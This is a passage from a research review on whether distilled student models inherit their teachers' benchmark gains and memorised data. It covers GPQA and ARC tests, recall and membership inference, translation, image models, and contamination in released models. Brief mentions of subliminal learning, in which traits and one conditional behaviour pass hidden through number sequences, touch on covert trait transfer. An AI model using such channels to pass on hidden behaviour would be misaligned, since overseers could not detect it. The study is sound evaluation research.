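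Each teacher then produced two sets of text. The first contained its answers to 3,000 general-knowledge questions from Dolly, a public set of prompts. The second contained its continuations of lists of numbers, as in the experiments on subliminal learning, of which the researchers kept 3,000 that were well formed. No question, option or answer letter from either benchmark appeared in the students' data. Some students trained on the text itself, while others trained to match the teacher's logits for its 1,000 most likely tokens at each position in the same text, with no weight on the true next token.

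The researchers shuffled the answer options differently for training and testing, so a student could gain nothing from knowing that the answer to a certain question was C. Such knowledge may explain some of the scores in their earlier study, *Data Laundering*. They also trained all of each model's weights, so any transfer they found cannot be an artefact of low-rank adaptation.

### Small gains on GPQA

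After training, the Qwen teacher scored 56.57% on GPQA Diamond and the Gemma teacher 64.65%. The table shows the students' scores.

| Student | Before distillation | Numbers, text | Numbers, logits | General answers, text | General answers, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.20% | 27.27% | 26.26% | 27.27% | 29.80% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.26% | 29.80% | 29.29% | 31.31% | 29.80% |
| Gemma-4B | 29.29% | 31.31% | 28.79% | 35.86% | 35.86% |
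| Gemma-2B | 25.25% | 29.29% | 28.28% | 29.80% | 28.79% |

Fifteen of the 16 scores went up, and Mansurov and colleagues conclude that benchmark knowledge passes through all four kinds of training. But the benchmark has only 198 questions, so the average gain of 3.17 points from number text amounts to about six questions. A score of 30% has a standard error of 3.3 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.6 points if their errors are independent, and less if the two models tend to get the same questions right. The largest gain in the table, Gemma-4B's 6.57 points, is about 1.4 times that 4.6-point standard error.

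The gains in 15 of the 16 results are together better evidence than any one result, but weaker evidence than if the results were independent. All four results for a student are measured against the same starting score, so if that score was low by chance, all four will tend to show a gain. Qwen3-1.7B started slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Nearly every result also comes from a single training run.

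Even taken at face value, these gains are much smaller than those of the BERT models. Training on GPQA raised the Qwen3-1.7B teacher's score by 32 points, while its same-sized students gained between 2 and 6. Gemma-4B students gained at most 6.57 points, while their teacher gained 35. The students therefore inherited less than 20% of their teacher's gain in every case, compared with about 69% for two-layer BERT. This is closer to the 5–14% that Luo and colleagues found on most of their classification tasks, although these figures do not subtract the effect of a clean teacher.

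### Larger gains on ARC-Challenge

| Student | Before distillation | Numbers, text | Numbers, logits | General answers, text | General answers, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.72% | 76.79% | 76.62% | 77.99% | 78.16% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.00% | 56.31% | 55.46% | 57.25% | 56.66% |
| Gemma-4B | 89.42% | 89.25% | 88.91% | 90.19% | 89.25% |
| Gemma-2B | 77.82% | 77.99% | 77.65% | 78.16% | 76.88% |

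The ARC-Challenge test has 1,172 questions, so its scores are much more precise than those on GPQA. Both Qwen students improved with every kind of training, the smaller one by 5.5 to 7.3 points. Their teacher had not trained on the test, so the students inherited skill at the task rather than memorised answers.

The Gemma students barely changed. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that they had little room to improve, which is plausible for Gemma-4B at 89% but not for Gemma-2B, which started more than ten points below its teacher. A simpler explanation is that the Gemma teacher learned nothing useful from ARC-Challenge that it could pass on. Training on the benchmark raised the Qwen3-1.7B teacher from 73.72% to 80.63%, but the Gemma-4B teacher scored 88.57% afterwards, slightly less than before. Students improved only where their teacher had, which makes the Qwen result more convincing.

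### The clean-teacher comparison

The researchers repeated the four kinds of training for Qwen3-0.6B with the original Qwen3-1.7B as a clean teacher.

| Benchmark | Training | Clean teacher | Benchmark-trained teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Numbers, text | 28.28% | 29.80% | 1.52 |
| GPQA | Numbers, logits | 28.28% | 29.29% | 1.01 |
| GPQA | General answers, text | 26.26% | 31.31% | 5.05 |
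| GPQA | General answers, logits | 25.76% | 29.80% | 4.04 |
| ARC-Challenge | Numbers, text | 47.44% | 56.31% | 8.87 |
| ARC-Challenge | Numbers, logits | 51.96% | 55.46% | 3.50 |
| ARC-Challenge | General answers, text | 49.23% | 57.25% | 8.02 |
| ARC-Challenge | General answers, logits | 48.98% | 56.66% | 7.68 |

On GPQA, the clean teacher's numbers raised the score by 2.02 points, more than half the gain from the contaminated teacher's numbers. The inherited gain is only three questions with text and two with logits. These results provide no evidence that GPQA answers can pass through number sequences, at least to this student. General answers produced larger inherited gains, but those could also be due to chance.

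On ARC-Challenge, the difference with number text is 8.87 points, more than four standard errors, so number sequences seem able to pass on something useful for the benchmark. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because two students trained on the same number text from the clean teacher differ by 4.5 points, which suggests that scores may vary by several points for reasons unrelated to what the teacher learned about ARC-Challenge. The clean teacher's number text also lowered the student's score by 2.56 points, which accounts for part of the 8.87-point difference.

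Number sequences from the GPQA teacher, which had trained on the test questions themselves, had much less effect than those from the teacher that had trained only on similar questions. This suggests that the sequences pass on mostly skill, because the GPQA teacher should have had the greater effect if they mainly passed on memorised answers.

The skill may have little to do with science. The teacher was trained only to produce the right letter, and the test presented its questions in exactly the same format. Multiple-choice scores often understate small models' knowledge, partly because many of these models have a strong bias towards answering A, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note. A student that inherited a better way of converting its knowledge into a letter would score higher without having learned any more science. Comparing the probabilities the student assigns to the wording of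 each answer, instead of to the letters, would show whether the gain persists in a different format.

The inherited gain on GPQA could partly reflect the same skill, because the clean teacher had no practice with lettered questions either. A better control would be a teacher trained only on the 250 questions in GPQA's main set that are not in GPQA Diamond, since it would get similar practice without seeing the test. Comparing its student with the student of a teacher trained on 250 questions that included the Diamond ones would come much closer to isolating the effect of inherited answers.

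The other three students had no clean-teacher comparison. The researchers considered it pointless when teacher and student are the same model, since the student would be learning from itself. That is right for logits, where the two models already agree. But training a model on its own sampled text can still change its weights, so a comparison would have been useful for the same-sized students that learned from text. The Gemma-2B student also had no comparison, although its teacher is a different model.

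### Students that start from different weights

The theorem about shared starting weights can't explain the gains of Qwen3-0.6B, which is smaller than its teacher. Starting from the teacher's weights did not seem to help much. On ARC-Challenge, the smaller Qwen student gained more than the student that began as a copy of its teacher, though it had more room to improve.

This is surprising, because traits have rarely passed between different models through numbers. Blank and colleagues tried to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between Qwen and OLMo in both directions, but students did not end up clearly above their starting rates, except for a rise of 1.3 points in one case. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a weak effect between model families. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Llama student named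 cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57–80% for a Qwen student.

Skills can also fail to pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on general answers from a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters. The student got 9.5% of the counting questions right, compared with 9.3% for a student of a clean teacher. Nemotron could learn the task, since it reached 80.9% when trained directly on counting.

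The two Qwen3 models are much more alike than Qwen and Llama or Qwen and Nemotron. Both learned from larger Qwen3 models, which may have given them similar internal connections despite their different sizes. If so, the ARC-Challenge result is weak evidence about students from another family. It still applies to the common practice of distilling a small model from a larger one in the same family. Repeating the experiment with a Qwen teacher and a Gemma student would show how much the family matters.

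### Text and logits

Students trained on the teacher's text did about as well as those trained on its logits. With general answers, both groups averaged 31.06% on GPQA, and the text-trained students scored slightly higher on ARC-Challenge (75.90% versus 75.24%). A teacher can therefore pass on benchmark gains even when it is available only through a chat window.

Mansurov and colleagues found that behaviours a teacher shows only in rare circumstances hardly passed to students through text but often passed through logits. Memorised answers are similar, since each responds to one particular question and has little effect on what the teacher writes about anything else. It would be odd for them to pass through text as easily as through logits when rare behaviours do not, which is another reason to suspect that the students mostly inherited skill rather than memorised answers. More data might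 change this. Dubiński and colleagues passed one conditional behaviour through text alone, but they needed 4.5 million number sequences, which is 50 times as many examples as they needed with the teacher's probabilities and far more than the 3,000 texts used here.

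## Measurements of verbatim memory and membership in distilled models

Test scores don't separate what a student has memorised from what it can work out, so researchers have also tested students directly for their teacher's training data. They check whether students reproduce the data verbatim, or use membership inference to detect which examples it contained. Distilled models usually reproduce much less than baselines do, but membership inference can often still identify which examples their teachers trained on.

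### The recall test

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million web texts. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the teacher's soft labels for the same texts, and a baseline model on the texts themselves. To test recall, they gave a model the first 50 tokens of a text and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly when it always chose the most probable token.

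The teacher recalled the most texts and the student the fewest, and the order was the same for other texts and model families.

| Models and texts | Teacher | Baseline | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, web texts | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Pythia, Wikipedia articles | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, synthetic texts | 0.05% | 0.0091% | 0.0012% |
| OLMo-2, web texts | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
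| Qwen3, web texts | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

A test this strict can turn a small difference in memory into a large difference in recall. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete 50 tokens without a mistake 61% of the time. At 95% per token, it will do so only 8% of the time. But the strictness doesn't explain the student's advantage, because the student also produced fewer continuations that were close to the original but not identical (502, compared with 1,104 for the baseline).

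### Which texts the student recalls

The teacher memorised 3,327 texts. The table divides them by whether the baseline also memorised them, and shows how many each kind of student recalled.

| Texts the teacher memorised | Number | Student, logit distillation | Student, sequence distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline memorised them too | 1,372 | 676 | 673 |
| Baseline did not | 1,955 | 18 | 50 |

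The baseline and logit counts pool three training runs, so a text counts if any of the three models memorised it.

The baseline, trained without a teacher, also memorised nearly all the texts that the students recalled. These texts are repetitive and predictable, and a file-compression program can shrink them to very few bytes. Duplicates don't explain why models memorise them, because the training data contained no duplicate texts. Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen3 models trained on the same data had no memorised texts in common.

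Borkar and colleagues call a text inherited if the teacher and student memorised it but the baseline didn't. By this measure, the student inherited 18 of 1,955 texts (0.9%) through logit distillation and 50 (2.6%) through sequence distillation. These numbers may be too high. The logit student itself trained on all these texts, so it might have memorised some of the 18 even with a teacher that had never seen them. The researchers did not distil from such a teacher.

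Inherited texts made up 13% of what the OLMo-2 student memorised and 27% of what the Qwen3 student memorised, compared with under 3% for Pythia on the same web texts. The Qwen3 student inherited about 700 texts, which is less than 3% of the 25,000 or more that its teacher had memorised and the baseline had not.

### Logit distillation and sequence distillation

Both Pythia students had an overall recall rate of 0.07%, and the logit student also memorised about 70% of the texts that the sequence student memorised. The main difference was that the sequence student inherited almost three times as many of the harder texts as the logit student.

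The sequence student saw little of the original text, which makes the difference more striking. The researchers gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each text and had it write the remaining 206. The student therefore saw the original next 50 tokens only for the 3,327 texts that the teacher could recite. It memorised 723 of these, or 22%. The baseline, which saw every text in full, memorised 41% of them.

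One plausible reason is that the sequence student trains on a recited passage as ordinary text, with each token as the only correct answer, whereas soft labels for the same passage also give some probability to other tokens.

However, sequence distillation does not always increase recall. Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, fine-tuned a GPT-2 teacher on 10,000 instructions with written responses, then distilled it into smaller GPT-2 models using the same instructions. The table shows how often each model reproduced a training response exactly, which the teacher did 65.4% of the time.

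| Student's parameters | Baseline | Logit distillation | Sequence distillation | Logit distillation, reverse loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 52.3% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| 360 million | 43.3% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 7.5% |
| 120 million | 33.0% | 10.0% | 12.9% | 6.0% |

Every student recalled less than its baseline, as in Pythia, but sequence distillation led to more recall than ordinary logit distillation only in the smallest model. The last column uses a reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i), where p is again the teacher's probability and q the student's. This loss penalises a student heavily for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, but only lightly for giving low probability to some that are likely. The choice of loss made a bigger difference here than the choice between logits and text.

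### Why soft labels reduce recall

To explain the student's low recall, Borkar and colleagues examined the 696 texts that the teacher and baseline had memorised but the logit student had not. They measured how much probability each model gave to the original continuation and how uncertain the model was about each token. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the probability of token i. Entropy is zero when a model puts all its probability on one token, and it rises as the probability spreads out. The following example is invented. There are five possible tokens, and A is the one in the original text.

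| Model | A | B | C | D | E | Entropy | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.22 | A |
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.23 | A |
| Student | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.56 | B |

The real models followed this pattern. The teacher gave the original text a high probability with low entropy. The baseline also gave it a high probability, but with much higher entropy. Borkar and colleagues call this "forced memorization" because the smaller model can't predict these texts well, but ordinary training keeps raising the probability of the true token. The student also had high entropy, but it gave the original text a low probability. The researchers argue that matching soft labels lets a student remain uncertain when it cannot match its teacher's confidence.

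This explanation is incomplete because the teacher was confident about these texts. At a temperature of 1, its soft labels would have been almost the same as the true labels and should have pushed the student towards memorising almost as strongly. The experiment used a temperature of 2, which would lower the teacher's probability for A in the example from 0.96 to 0.71. This flatter target may have kept the student from memorising, which would fit the finding that students recalled less as the temperature rose.

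### Removing the memorised texts

The logit student was trained on all of its teacher's training data, so these results don't show how much of a teacher's memorisation passes to a student that was never trained on those texts.

In a further experiment that came closer to clean data, the researchers removed the 706 texts that the student had memorised and trained a new student on the rest, using the same teacher, which had seen all one million texts. The new student memorised four texts, none of them among the 706. Earlier studies had found that removing memorised texts can lead a model to memorise others instead, but that hardly happened here.

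Borkar and colleagues don't state whether they tested the new student on the 706 removed texts. If they did, none of those texts reached it through the teacher, which would be good evidence that verbatim memory does not pass through clean data. If they tested only the remaining texts, the result shows that the student memorised little of what remained. The new student was also still trained entirely on texts from the teacher's training data, with only the most predictable ones removed.

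A developer can identify such texts before distillation. A simple classifier that used only how well the teacher predicts a text and how well the text compresses found every memorised text in its test sets, and 99.4% of the texts it flagged were memorised. Those test sets contained three ordinary texts for each memorised one. In the full data, where only one text in about 1,400 is memorised, a classifier with the same error rate would wrongly flag about 2,000 texts along with the 706 memorised ones. Removing every flagged text would still discard less than 0.3% of the data. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that its method, at a 10% cut-off, caught 90.7% of the texts a distilled model would memorise and 86.0% of those a directly trained model would memorise.

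Such filters would do little to protect a benchmark, because they find text that a student is likely to reproduce verbatim. That text is mostly repetitive, unlike a typical exam question.

### More memorisation in machine translation

Translation models gave the opposite result. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained teachers on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs in each of five language directions. The students trained on their teachers' translations of the same source sentences, while the baselines trained on the original translations.

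The teachers reproduced an average of 18.4% of the original translations exactly, so a student was trained on only that share of them. Even so, students reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations, in relative terms, than baselines did.

The difference was much larger for extractive memorisation. A model has extractively memorised a translation if it produces the whole translation after seeing no more than 75% of the source sentence. In one example, a student received the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago national team" without the words for "in football", and still produced "Trinidad and Tobago national football team".

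The rate of extractive memorisation is

translations produced from at most 75% of the source / translations reproduced exactly from the full source

The rate's denominator is the set of translations a model can reproduce, not the whole training set. The students' rate was 57% higher than the baselines', averaged over the five directions. The table's last two columns give the number of extractively memorised translations.

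| Direction | Teacher's rate | Baseline's rate | Student's rate | Baseline's number | Student's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.88% | 0.36% | 0.63% | 12,000 | 22,000 |
| German to English | 0.59% | 0.32% | 0.45% | 12,000 | 17,000 |
| Polish to English | 3.74% | 0.84% | 1.43% | 9,000 | 17,000 |
| English to Polish | 4.74% | 2.39% | 3.35% | 24,000 | 35,000 |
| French to German | 0.55% | 0.26% | 0.41% | 4,000 | 6,000 |

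The students have higher counts as well as higher rates, so the choice of denominator did not create the effect. But extractive memorisation is rare in every model. For English to German, 22,000 translations are less than 0.05% of the training pairs.

Students also memorised their teachers' mistakes. One teacher had copied a website's name into a translation, and its student later added the name even when the source sentence no longer contained it. Of the translations that students extractively memorised, 59% were in the teacher's wording and 41% in the original wording.

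### Hallucinations and a partial fix

Students also hallucinated more than baselines. In one type of hallucination, a model repeats the same phrase ten or more times. Students did this 31% more often than baselines on average, though not when translating from Polish to English. In the other type, a model gives the same translation for at least five different source sentences, and students did this 13.8% more often.

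Students got stuck more often than the baselines, even though their teachers got stuck less often. This is probably because even a rare fault adds up over a large training set. The English-to-German teacher got stuck on 0.012% of sentences, which would be almost 6,000 of its 48 million, and the student trained on those outputs as if they were correct. In the main experiments, the teacher always took the most probable next token. When it instead kept several candidate translations and chose among them at the end, students got stuck less often than the baselines.

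Dankers and Raunak also tried correcting the teacher before it produced any training text. They selected 500,000 sentence pairs on which the teacher was confident and nearly reproduced the original translation, then fine-tuned the teacher on them for 200 steps. This reduced the student's rate of extractive memorisation by 23.7% on average, and the student got stuck 58.9% less often, with almost no change in translation quality. Fine-tuning on random pairs reduced extractive memorisation by about half as much and did not stop students from getting stuck.

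The fix's effect varied considerably between languages, and extractive memorisation fell in only four of the five directions. If a rate started 57% above the baseline's, a 23.7% reduction would still leave it about 20% above. Developers worried about inherited test answers may find it more useful that such a brief change to the teacher can alter what its student memorises.

### Why the studies disagree

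Sequence distillation does not explain the conflict, because Borkar and colleagues' sequence student also recalled less than its baseline. The students' access to the original data does not explain it either, because in both studies sequence students saw an original continuation or translation only if the teacher had reproduced it.

The tasks differ in ways that probably matter more. Translation teachers reproduced 18.4% of the originals, over 50 times the Pythia teacher's share, so their students received far more of the original data. A source sentence also narrows down its translation much more than the first half of a web page narrows down the second. A good translation model will often produce the original wording without having memorised it, and the students were better translators than the baselines.

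The size of the increase also depends on the metric. The translation students were only 3.4% above their baselines on exact reproduction, the metric closest to the recall test. The 57% figure is for how often a model completes a translation too early. A student trained on a teacher's translations, which are more uniform than human ones, might more easily guess how a familiar phrase ends.

Differences in training probably play some part, since the Pythia students started from pretrained models, whereas the translation students learned from scratch. When the teacher considered several candidates, students translating between English and German fell slightly below the baseline's rate of extractive memorisation, though French-to-German students stayed above it.

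Task and metric together seem to explain most of the conflict. Applying both metrics to the same students would test this.

One of Dankers and Raunak's results also fits the Pythia findings. For a sample of translations, they estimated how much less probable each was under a model that had not trained on it. A large drop means the teacher could produce the translation only by memorising it. Students reproduced translations with large drops less often than others. The translations that pass to students therefore seem to be mostly ones that were easy to learn anyway.

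### Detecting the teacher's training data

Recall tests can miss information that affects a student's behaviour without letting it recite anything. Membership inference can pick up weaker traces.

In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) were among the first to study membership inference in distillation systematically. In one experiment, they trained image classifiers as teachers, then trained the students on separate images with near-duplicates removed. They could often still tell from a student whether its teacher had trained on a particular image. Distillation gave some protection on average, but for many images it made membership hardly any harder to infer.

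One of the teachers' training images was a red parrot with the label "bird". The researchers could tell with 73% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, whether the parrot had been in the teacher's training data, using only a model's predictions for ten other images. Only two of the ten images were birds. Most of the others showed different things in similar reds, and a teacher trained on the parrot gave these a slightly higher probability of being birds.

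This kind of leak could carry memorised test answers through clean data. Most of the information was in the scores for "bird", the memorised image's class, on images of other classes. In its random-label experiments, *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* traced the recovery of held-out labels to the same part of the soft label.

The leak grew when the researchers put the near-duplicates back. It shrank somewhat at lower temperatures, whereas recall increased. These results are compatible because a higher temperature reveals more about the teacher but trains the student less strongly towards the exact tokens needed for verbatim recall.

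Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) applied the clean-data design to language models in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*. They split 11,000 instruction-response pairs into two halves with almost no overlapping wording, one for the teacher and one for the student, and compared six distillation methods.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a membership test ranks a random training example above a random example from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5. Tests on the teachers mostly had AUCs above 0.9. The best tests on students had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the distillation method, so every method leaked some information about data the student had never seen. Smaller students leaked less. Sequence distillation was among the leakiest methods, perhaps because teachers repeat parts of their training data in the text they generate.

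Zhang and colleagues also tested recall of 32-token passages. For 11.35% of the examples, the student recalled the same number of tokens as its teacher. The researchers interpret this as inherited memorisation, but the figure is hard to assess. Two models can match by each recalling only a few easy tokens, and the researchers did not compare these students with students of a teacher that had never seen the examples.

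The two kinds of test also gave different results for which tasks leak most. Membership was easiest to detect for creative writing, brainstorming and general questions, with AUCs near 0.9 for some of them, and hardest for classification and questions about a supplied passage, with AUCs below 0.6. Recall was highest for those last two tasks, probably because their answers are short and a competent model can work them out. A student that answers "positive" to a question about a film review matches the training data whether or not it has memorised anything. A rise in a benchmark score could likewise come from either memorisation or competence.

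### On-policy students

In on-policy distillation, the student trains on text it has written itself, which might seem safer. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied a version in which the teacher sees a reference answer to each question while it grades the student's attempt. The student sees only the question. They trained 15 students on mathematics, medical questions or programming.

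One obvious check is whether a student model gives unusually high probability to the reference answers of the questions used in training. For one mathematics student model, this check had an AUC of 0.516, hardly better than guessing. Across all 15 students, the best existing method for each had an average AUC of 0.614. The study's own method, which examines text that the student generates, averaged 0.875. Existing methods averaged up to 0.826 on the same generated text, so most of the improvement came from using that text.

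The training therefore changed how the students wrote about particular questions but barely changed the probability of the reference answers. The signal came from few tokens. In the mathematics student, only about 7% of tokens were more probable than in every comparison model trained on other questions.

These students trained on the questions without the reference answers, so they were not clean in the usual sense. The experiment also detected which questions were used in distillation, not what the teacher had memorised beforehand. Still, it shows that a student's low probability for a benchmark's official answers is weak evidence that it has not benefited from them, since it might have learned steps that lead to the right answer with different wording.

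### Image models

Image classifiers allow a more direct measure of memorisation. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, used a score that compares models trained with and without a given example:

memorisation = accuracy on the example when it is in the training data − accuracy when it is not

If 95% of models classify a picture correctly after training on it, but only 25% do so when it is left out of training, its memorisation score is the difference, 0.70. A picture that every model classifies correctly in both cases scores zero. The score is averaged over many models because a single model could classify a picture correctly by luck.

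Lukasik and colleagues found that distillation reduced students' memorisation of training images while improving their accuracy on new ones. The reduction was greatest for images that larger models memorise more, many of which are ambiguous or mislabelled. This resembles the Pythia result, where distillation mainly reduced memorisation of texts that were hard for a model of the student's size. Lukasik and colleagues measured what students memorise from their own training examples, so they did not test whether a teacher's memory of some images passes to a student trained on different ones.

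Distillation also reduces copying in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, Jiang and Zou (2026) trained teachers on small sets of images to make them memorise, then distilled them into students that generate images in only one or a few steps. With 3,000 images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, 21.68% of the teacher's outputs were close copies of training images, compared with 2.83% of the student's. With 5,000 images from ImageNet, the figures were 17.4% and 2.67%. The students' image quality was similar to the teachers', so lower quality does not explain the reduction in copying.

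The effect was much weaker in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, where the average similarity between generated and training images fell only from 0.361 to 0.338 in one setting. The students' copying also tended to rise slowly as distillation continued, though it stayed well below the teacher's.

### Recall and test scores

Most of these studies found that students recite or copy less than their teachers and baselines. A student could still inherit its teacher's test score, because choosing an answer takes much less information than reciting a passage.

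The Pythia student had a perplexity of about 17 on new text, so predicting a token was on average as hard as choosing among 17 equally likely ones. This is about 4.1 bits per token, or about 205 bits for a typical passage of 50 tokens. Choosing one of four answers takes at most 2 bits, and less if the student already gives the right option a probability above one in four. All the answers in GPQA Diamond together take at most 396 bits, which is less than two such passages contain.

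The recall test can also mislead, because it measures whether a student has memorised a question's wording rather than its answer. Given the first 50 tokens of an exam question, a student may reproduce the next 50 without having learned the answer. Conversely, the two-layer BERT student that scored 74% on GPQA could not have reproduced any question, because it output only a score for each of the four options.

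Membership inference has the opposite weakness, because it can detect a trace too faint to change any answer. Working out whether a teacher was trained on the red parrot does not show that its student recognises the parrot any better. Researchers have to measure the student's score to find out whether the teacher's memorisation has raised it.

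## Scores of released distilled models on old and fresh tests

Nobody has traced a released model's inflated test score to its teacher alone. Outsiders can't retrain a released student with a clean teacher, so they rely on indirect evidence, mostly developers' training reports and differences between scores on old and new tests.

### How developers distilled recent models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six models distilled from its reasoning model R1. Four are Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two are Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek trained them on reasoning text written by R1, a method called sequence distillation. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares them with their undistilled counterparts.

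*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the teacher alternated between supervised training and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded. For one supervised step, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek had an earlier version of the model write candidate answers, kept the best and mixed them with other data to make about 800,000 samples. A model gets a question right more often if it has memorised the answer, so this selection could have favoured leaked questions over equally hard new ones.

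The *Qwen3 Technical Report* names Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teachers whose logits the six smaller Qwen3 models learned to match.

Google distilled Gemma 3 during pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the largest model was trained on 14 trillion tokens. At each position, the developers sampled the teacher's logits for 256 of the 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary, choosing likely tokens more often.

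*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes two distilled models, Super with 120 billion parameters and Lightning with 30 billion. Both started from existing Nemotron 3 models and trained for a trillion tokens, each with the next-larger Nemotron 3 model as its teacher. Each student learned to match its teacher's probabilities for the teacher's 128 most likely tokens, plus the combined probability of all other tokens. The true next token had a tenth of the weight in the loss (α = 0.9).

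These settings would probably not stop a leak. In the GPQA experiments, BERT students inherited answers even when true labels had far more weight than they do here. In Pythia, animal preferences passed best through the teacher's 5 to 30 most likely tokens. The extra entry also avoids a distortion seen in the random-label experiments, where replacing small probabilities with zero gave the student false values.

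NVIDIA distilled Lightning on text from the pretraining data of its largest model, Ultra 3. It used the same recipe for Super, with Ultra 3 as the teacher, so teacher and student apparently trained on some of the same text. If that text contained a test item, both models would have seen it, and nobody could tell from Super's score whether Super had learned the item directly from the text or through Ultra 3.

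### What decontamination covers

Deleting test items from a student's training text can't remove what its teacher has already learned. For example, Gemma 3's developers removed evaluation sets from its pretraining data, but that doesn't show whether the teacher's data were clean.

Developers' searches for test items are also narrow. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the developers described looks for matching text. DeepSeek-R1's filter searched for shared runs of ten words or tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math's for runs of 13. Google mentioned a semantic filter for Gemini 2.5 but did not describe it. For newer releases, developers often gave no details or referred readers to older reports.

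*K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a report on a family of open models, states that contamination was rare for the 18 benchmarks on which it gives results. The developers searched documents for runs of eight tokens shared with a benchmark item, extended each match and removed documents with an overlap score of at least 0.85. They state that this filter misses paraphrased or translated items, so their finding applies only to close copies.

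*DeepDistill* (2025) describes a stricter filter for training questions. The developers removed near-exact matches to test questions, as well as questions whose meaning was too similar to a test question's, as measured with a model that represents text as numbers. But they concentrated on one test, AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition with 30 questions. A student trained on the remaining 3.34 million questions could be fairly clean for AIME 2024 but still contaminated with questions from other tests.

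*Olmo 3* (2025) explains that its developers concentrated their filtering on midtraining, the stage after the main pretraining run, because earlier studies had found that models memorise most near the end of training. The first version of the filter missed items from SQuAD v2, a reading test, because of a preprocessing error. The most serious leak that outsiders later found was in a stage after midtraining.

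### Public tests in the training data of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. The model had scored 18% on ZebraLogic after supervised training, 28.4% after training on preferences between answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning.

The researchers attribute the first rise to better reasoning, because they found no copies of ZebraLogic in the preference data. They attribute the second to the leak, but reinforcement learning could also have improved the model's reasoning, so the leak may account for only part of the last 4.5 points.

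The search for semantic duplicates covered all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. It found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of the problems checked from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. A search of all the pretraining data would probably find more.

These may not all count as contamination. Of 1,150 confirmed CodeForces matches, 15.3% restated the test problem almost word for word and 9.9% were paraphrases in the same language. Another 63.2% posed a different problem that the same algorithm solves. A programmer who learned an algorithm from one exercise and used it in another would normally get credit for knowing how to program. The duplicates are still a problem for anyone who uses the benchmark to test whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

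Olmo 3's leaks are probably not unusual. Outsiders could find them because its developers published their data, but most teacher models' developers do not publish theirs.

### Public tests in Qwen's memory

When the training data are secret, researchers can still test what a model remembers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often they reproduced the rest exactly. The problem sets included MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems; the AMC, another US competition; and LiveMathBench, which was new in May 2025.

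| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 33.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 42.2% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, before distillation | 32.0% | 41.0% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B, before distillation | 43.6% | 48.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled | 5.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B, distilled | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
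| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Skill at mathematics cannot explain this pattern. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are the same kind of exam, but the undistilled Qwen models could complete problems only from the older one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of the text, compared with 72.2% when given all of it.

These results make it harder to show that students inherit memorisation from their teachers. The distilled Qwen3 models had already memorised material from MATH-500 before distillation. DeepSeek's two smallest students were built on Qwen2.5-Math models, so if either does well on MATH-500, any memorised answers could have come from its own pretraining rather than from R1.

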